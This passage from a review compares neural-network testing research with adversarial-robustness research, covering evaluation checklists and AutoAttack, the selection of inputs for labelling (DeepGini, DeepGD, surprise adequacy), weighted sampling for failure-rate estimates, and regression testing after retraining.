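The audited papers date from 2018 to 2022, and some of the tools they could have used appeared during that period. FGSM, PGD, the C&W attack and adversarial training were available by the end of 2017, and the checklist followed in February 2019. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack in March of that year, and RobustBench made defended networks easy to download later in the year. A tester writing in 2018 could therefore have run PGD with many steps but not AutoAttack, and by 2021 testers had little excuse for relying on FGSM.

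Much of the checklist needs no special software, such as stating a threat model, reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, and checking that a larger permitted change always makes an attack more successful. For defences meant to be general, Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying rotations, translations, common corruptions and random noise, which testers already used. They warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could meet every item, and one of the strongest defences known at the time, by Mądry and colleagues, did not meet them all.

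Some robustness researchers explicitly adopted the checklist. A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) addresses each item in an appendix. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) still cited the checklist as the reason for running AutoAttack. AutoAttack meets several items at once because it combines different attacks and automatically checks that they have converged.

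Recent testing papers have adopted parts of robustness evaluation. In 2026, TwinFuzz included partly defended networks in its evaluation but not AutoAttack, and FuzzInsight included held-out images but no gradient attack.

The large 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues also keeps its retraining and evaluation data separate, and it includes random selection as a control. But none of its 13 networks appears to have a defence. One network scored 50.06% on a set of MNIST digits, half of which had been attacked. It normally gets 98.68% right, so it must have failed on nearly all the attacked half. The researchers also evaluated retrained networks on the existing attack images instead of generating new attacks against those networks. Separate evaluation data is more common than strong attacks in these three papers, though three is a small sample.

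### Choosing what to label

A company may collect millions of unlabelled images and be able to pay for only a few hundred labels. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed labelling the images on which the network is least certain. For a test $t$ to which the network gives probabilities $p_{t,1}, \dots, p_{t,N}$ over $N$ classes, the score is

$$\xi(t) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}^2$$

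An image's score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's probabilities for that image would differ. A tester runs the network on every image, calculates the scores, and has people label the images from highest score to lowest until the money runs out. An image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 scores 0.64, so it comes before one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which scores 0.34.

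Feng and colleagues rated each ordering on a scale from 0 (all the errors last) to 1 (all the errors first). For a LeNet-5 on the MNIST test set, DeepGini scored 0.984 and the best coverage method 0.658. DeepGini took under half a second, while one version of k-multisection coverage took more than nine hours and scored 0.599.

DeepGini relies on networks being less certain when they are wrong, so it puts confident errors near the end of its ranking. An image that fools a network at 97.6% confidence, the average for FGSM in the 2014 paper, would get an uncertainty score of only about 0.05. But when Feng and colleagues added images from four attacks to the test set, DeepGini's ranking still scored 0.991, so the weakness must depend on the attack and the network.

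DeepGini may also choose many images that fail for the same reason. In DeepGD, Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore look for a set of images with both high average uncertainty and high variety. They measure variety by the volume that the images' feature vectors span, which is zero if two images have identical features. A genetic algorithm starts from random sets, combines the more uncertain images from different sets, and replaces some that add little variety. DeepGD found the largest share of fault clusters, up to 4 percentage points more than the second-best method. But VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring variety and for defining the clusters, which probably favoured DeepGD.

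Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods for selecting which inputs to label. For a LeNet-5 on MNIST, with an average of 125 labels, random selection found 1 error, neuron coverage found 2, DeepGini found 51 and distance-based surprise adequacy found 60. Over all the classification tasks, surprise adequacy found an average of 105 errors and DeepGini found 59, but surprise adequacy was about ten times slower.

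Most of this evidence comes from images. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tried 13 selection strategies on 17 language models that classify code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Uncertainty again predicted failures well, but other findings from image classifiers did not carry over, and the best strategy varied with the task and the model. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) has since applied test selection to AI agents.

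A tester also has to decide when to stop labelling. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost $c$ of a label with the value $v$ of finding a fault, and stops when the estimated discovery rate falls below $c/v$. If a label costs $1 and finding a fault is worth $20 to the developer, labelling should stop once fewer than one label in 20 reveals a fault. In the paper's experiments, this method found 65% to 84% of the faults with 9% to 31% of the labelling budget.

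Machine learning had long had its own version of this work, active learning, in which a program selects for labelling the examples that should improve training most. Feng and colleagues say that DeepGini's benefit for retraining follows from active learning and is not their contribution. Testers added the aim of finding failures early, whether or not anyone retrains the network. Attack researchers seldom faced the labelling problem because they assume that each attacked image keeps its seed's label. The human studies suggest that this assumption can be doubtful, and where it is, attack researchers would also have to decide which images to show to people.

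### Failure rates in use

Operational testing estimates how often a program will fail on the inputs its users give it. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) argues that neural networks need it because ordinary test data may not represent those inputs. Labelling a random sample gives a fair estimate, but if the network is accurate, most of the labelled inputs will be ones it gets right.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, describe several ways to find more failures and still get a fair estimate. One of them works as follows:

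1. The tester collects $N$ unlabelled inputs from use.
2. Each input gets a risk score, such as one minus the network's confidence.
3. The tester draws $n$ inputs, with the probability $\pi_i$ of drawing input $i$ proportional to its score.
4. People label the drawn inputs, and $z_i$ is 1 if the network was wrong and 0 if it was right.
5. The tester gives each failure a weight of $1/\pi_i$, so that failures on inputs with a high chance of selection count for less:

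$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{nN} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and 100 of them have a risk score nine times as high as the other 900. Each doubtful input then has a probability of 1/200 on every draw, and each of the others has 1/1,800. In 200 draws, the tester can expect about 100 from each group. If the network is wrong on 40 of the doubtful ones and 1 of the others, the estimated failure rate is

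$$\frac{40 \times 200 + 1 \times 1{,}800}{200 \times 1{,}000} = 4.9\%$$

The tester has found 41 failures, whereas 200 random draws at that failure rate would find about 10. However, the estimate can jump, because a failure adds 0.9 points to it when the network is confident about the input, compared with 0.1 when the network is unsure.

Guerriero and colleagues tested the method with 200 labels on three networks per dataset. The average numbers of failures found were:

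| Sampling | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Weighted by low confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weighted method estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling, but on CIFAR-100 random sampling was significantly better. The inputs that stood in for real use came from the same datasets as the training images, so the experiment tests the sampling method but not whether a tester can collect inputs that represent real use.

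Zhang and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict on such methods. In their classification experiments, random selection misjudged accuracy by 2.0 points on average, while DeepEST, from the 2021 paper, was off by 22.7. But they seem to have left out the weights, without which a method that deliberately collects failures will look inaccurate. On LeNet-5, the network misclassified an average of 27.8% of the digits DeepEST selected, while its true error rate was 1.3%. The difference of 26.5 points is almost exactly the estimation error they report for DeepEST there (26.35).

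Asgari and colleagues did apply the corrections, but DeepEST's typical error was still larger than that of random sampling, at 5 to 10 points compared with 2.5 to 3.4. The most reliable strategies divided the inputs into groups by risk score and sampled from every group. With 200 labels, their errors were 1.9 to 2.8 points at best. Random sampling would need roughly 300 to 520 labels to match that, since its error falls with the square root of the number of labels. This comparison somewhat favors the grouped strategies, because it uses whichever risk score turned out best for each task.

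Machine learning researchers addressed the same concern with benchmarks for distribution shift, a change in the kind of input a network receives. The common corruptions are one example. Guerriero and colleagues cite another, by Recht and others, in which accuracy on newly collected pictures was 3% to 15% lower than the published figures for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet. These benchmarks let researchers compare networks on the same pictures, but a hospital or carmaker still has to sample its own inputs to learn its failure rate.

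### Repairs that break something

When developers fix an ordinary program, they rerun the tests that it used to pass. This is regression testing, and a neural network needs it even more because retraining can change every weight. The procedure is simple. The developer sets aside labelled inputs that play no part in the repair, records which ones the old network gets right, runs the repaired network on them, and counts those that have gone from right to wrong. If $r$ is the share of inputs repaired and $b$ the share broken, then

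$$\text{change in accuracy} = r - b$$

Without a count of newly broken answers, a reader can't tell whether a half-point rise in accuracy on 10,000 images came from 50 repairs and no damage or from 550 repairs and 500 broken answers.

The testing studies discussed here mostly report the change in accuracy, and a fall in accuracy still gives a lower limit on the share of inputs that went from right to wrong. Zhang and colleagues retrained a network that checks Android apps for malware, using 50 to 200 apps selected from a test set that included apps from a later period, and none of the original training data. The distance version of surprise adequacy was the best selection method for finding failures, since every app it selected was one the network had got wrong. It was also the worst method for choosing retraining data, at least in this setup. Accuracy on the remaining apps fell by an average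 of 27.9 points, so on average at least 27.9% of them went from right to wrong. Retraining on randomly selected apps raised accuracy by 0.8 points.

Retraining can harm a network even when the training set still includes the original data. Retraining a film-review classifier lowered its accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 points with all 15 selection methods. Ghamizi and colleagues found in fine-tuning experiments that robustness can disappear in the same way.

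Machine learning researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The 2019 checklist includes reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, which is a partial safeguard and is common in robustness papers. Testers had an older and stricter habit of checking individual cases, but in these studies they seldom checked their repaired networks that way.

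### How each side could reply

Testers could object that the audit judges them by another field's goal. They want a procedure that a development team can follow from collecting inputs to approving a release, and that covers the conditions of use. A team that finds its pedestrian detector failing in fog has learned something useful even if it never runs AutoAttack. This objection is fair for papers that claimed only to find failures, but not for those that claimed a gain in robustness and measured it with weak attacks, or those that counted near-copies of one failure as separate bugs.

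Attack researchers could reply that they left average failure rates aside because sampling already measures them. Carlini and colleagues say that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to measure the average case. The sampling studies partly support this, since random sampling proved hard to beat. But random sampling is much worse at revealing rare failures, as the one-in-a-billion example from Carlini and colleagues showed.

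They also defend the epsilon-ball. They accept that it matches real threats poorly, but argue that its exact definition lets researchers test claims and compare defences. They add that a network which cannot withstand such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. That is reasonable for an attacker who can make both faint and larger changes, but it does not extend to ordinary conditions. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training can even make a network perform worse in fog.
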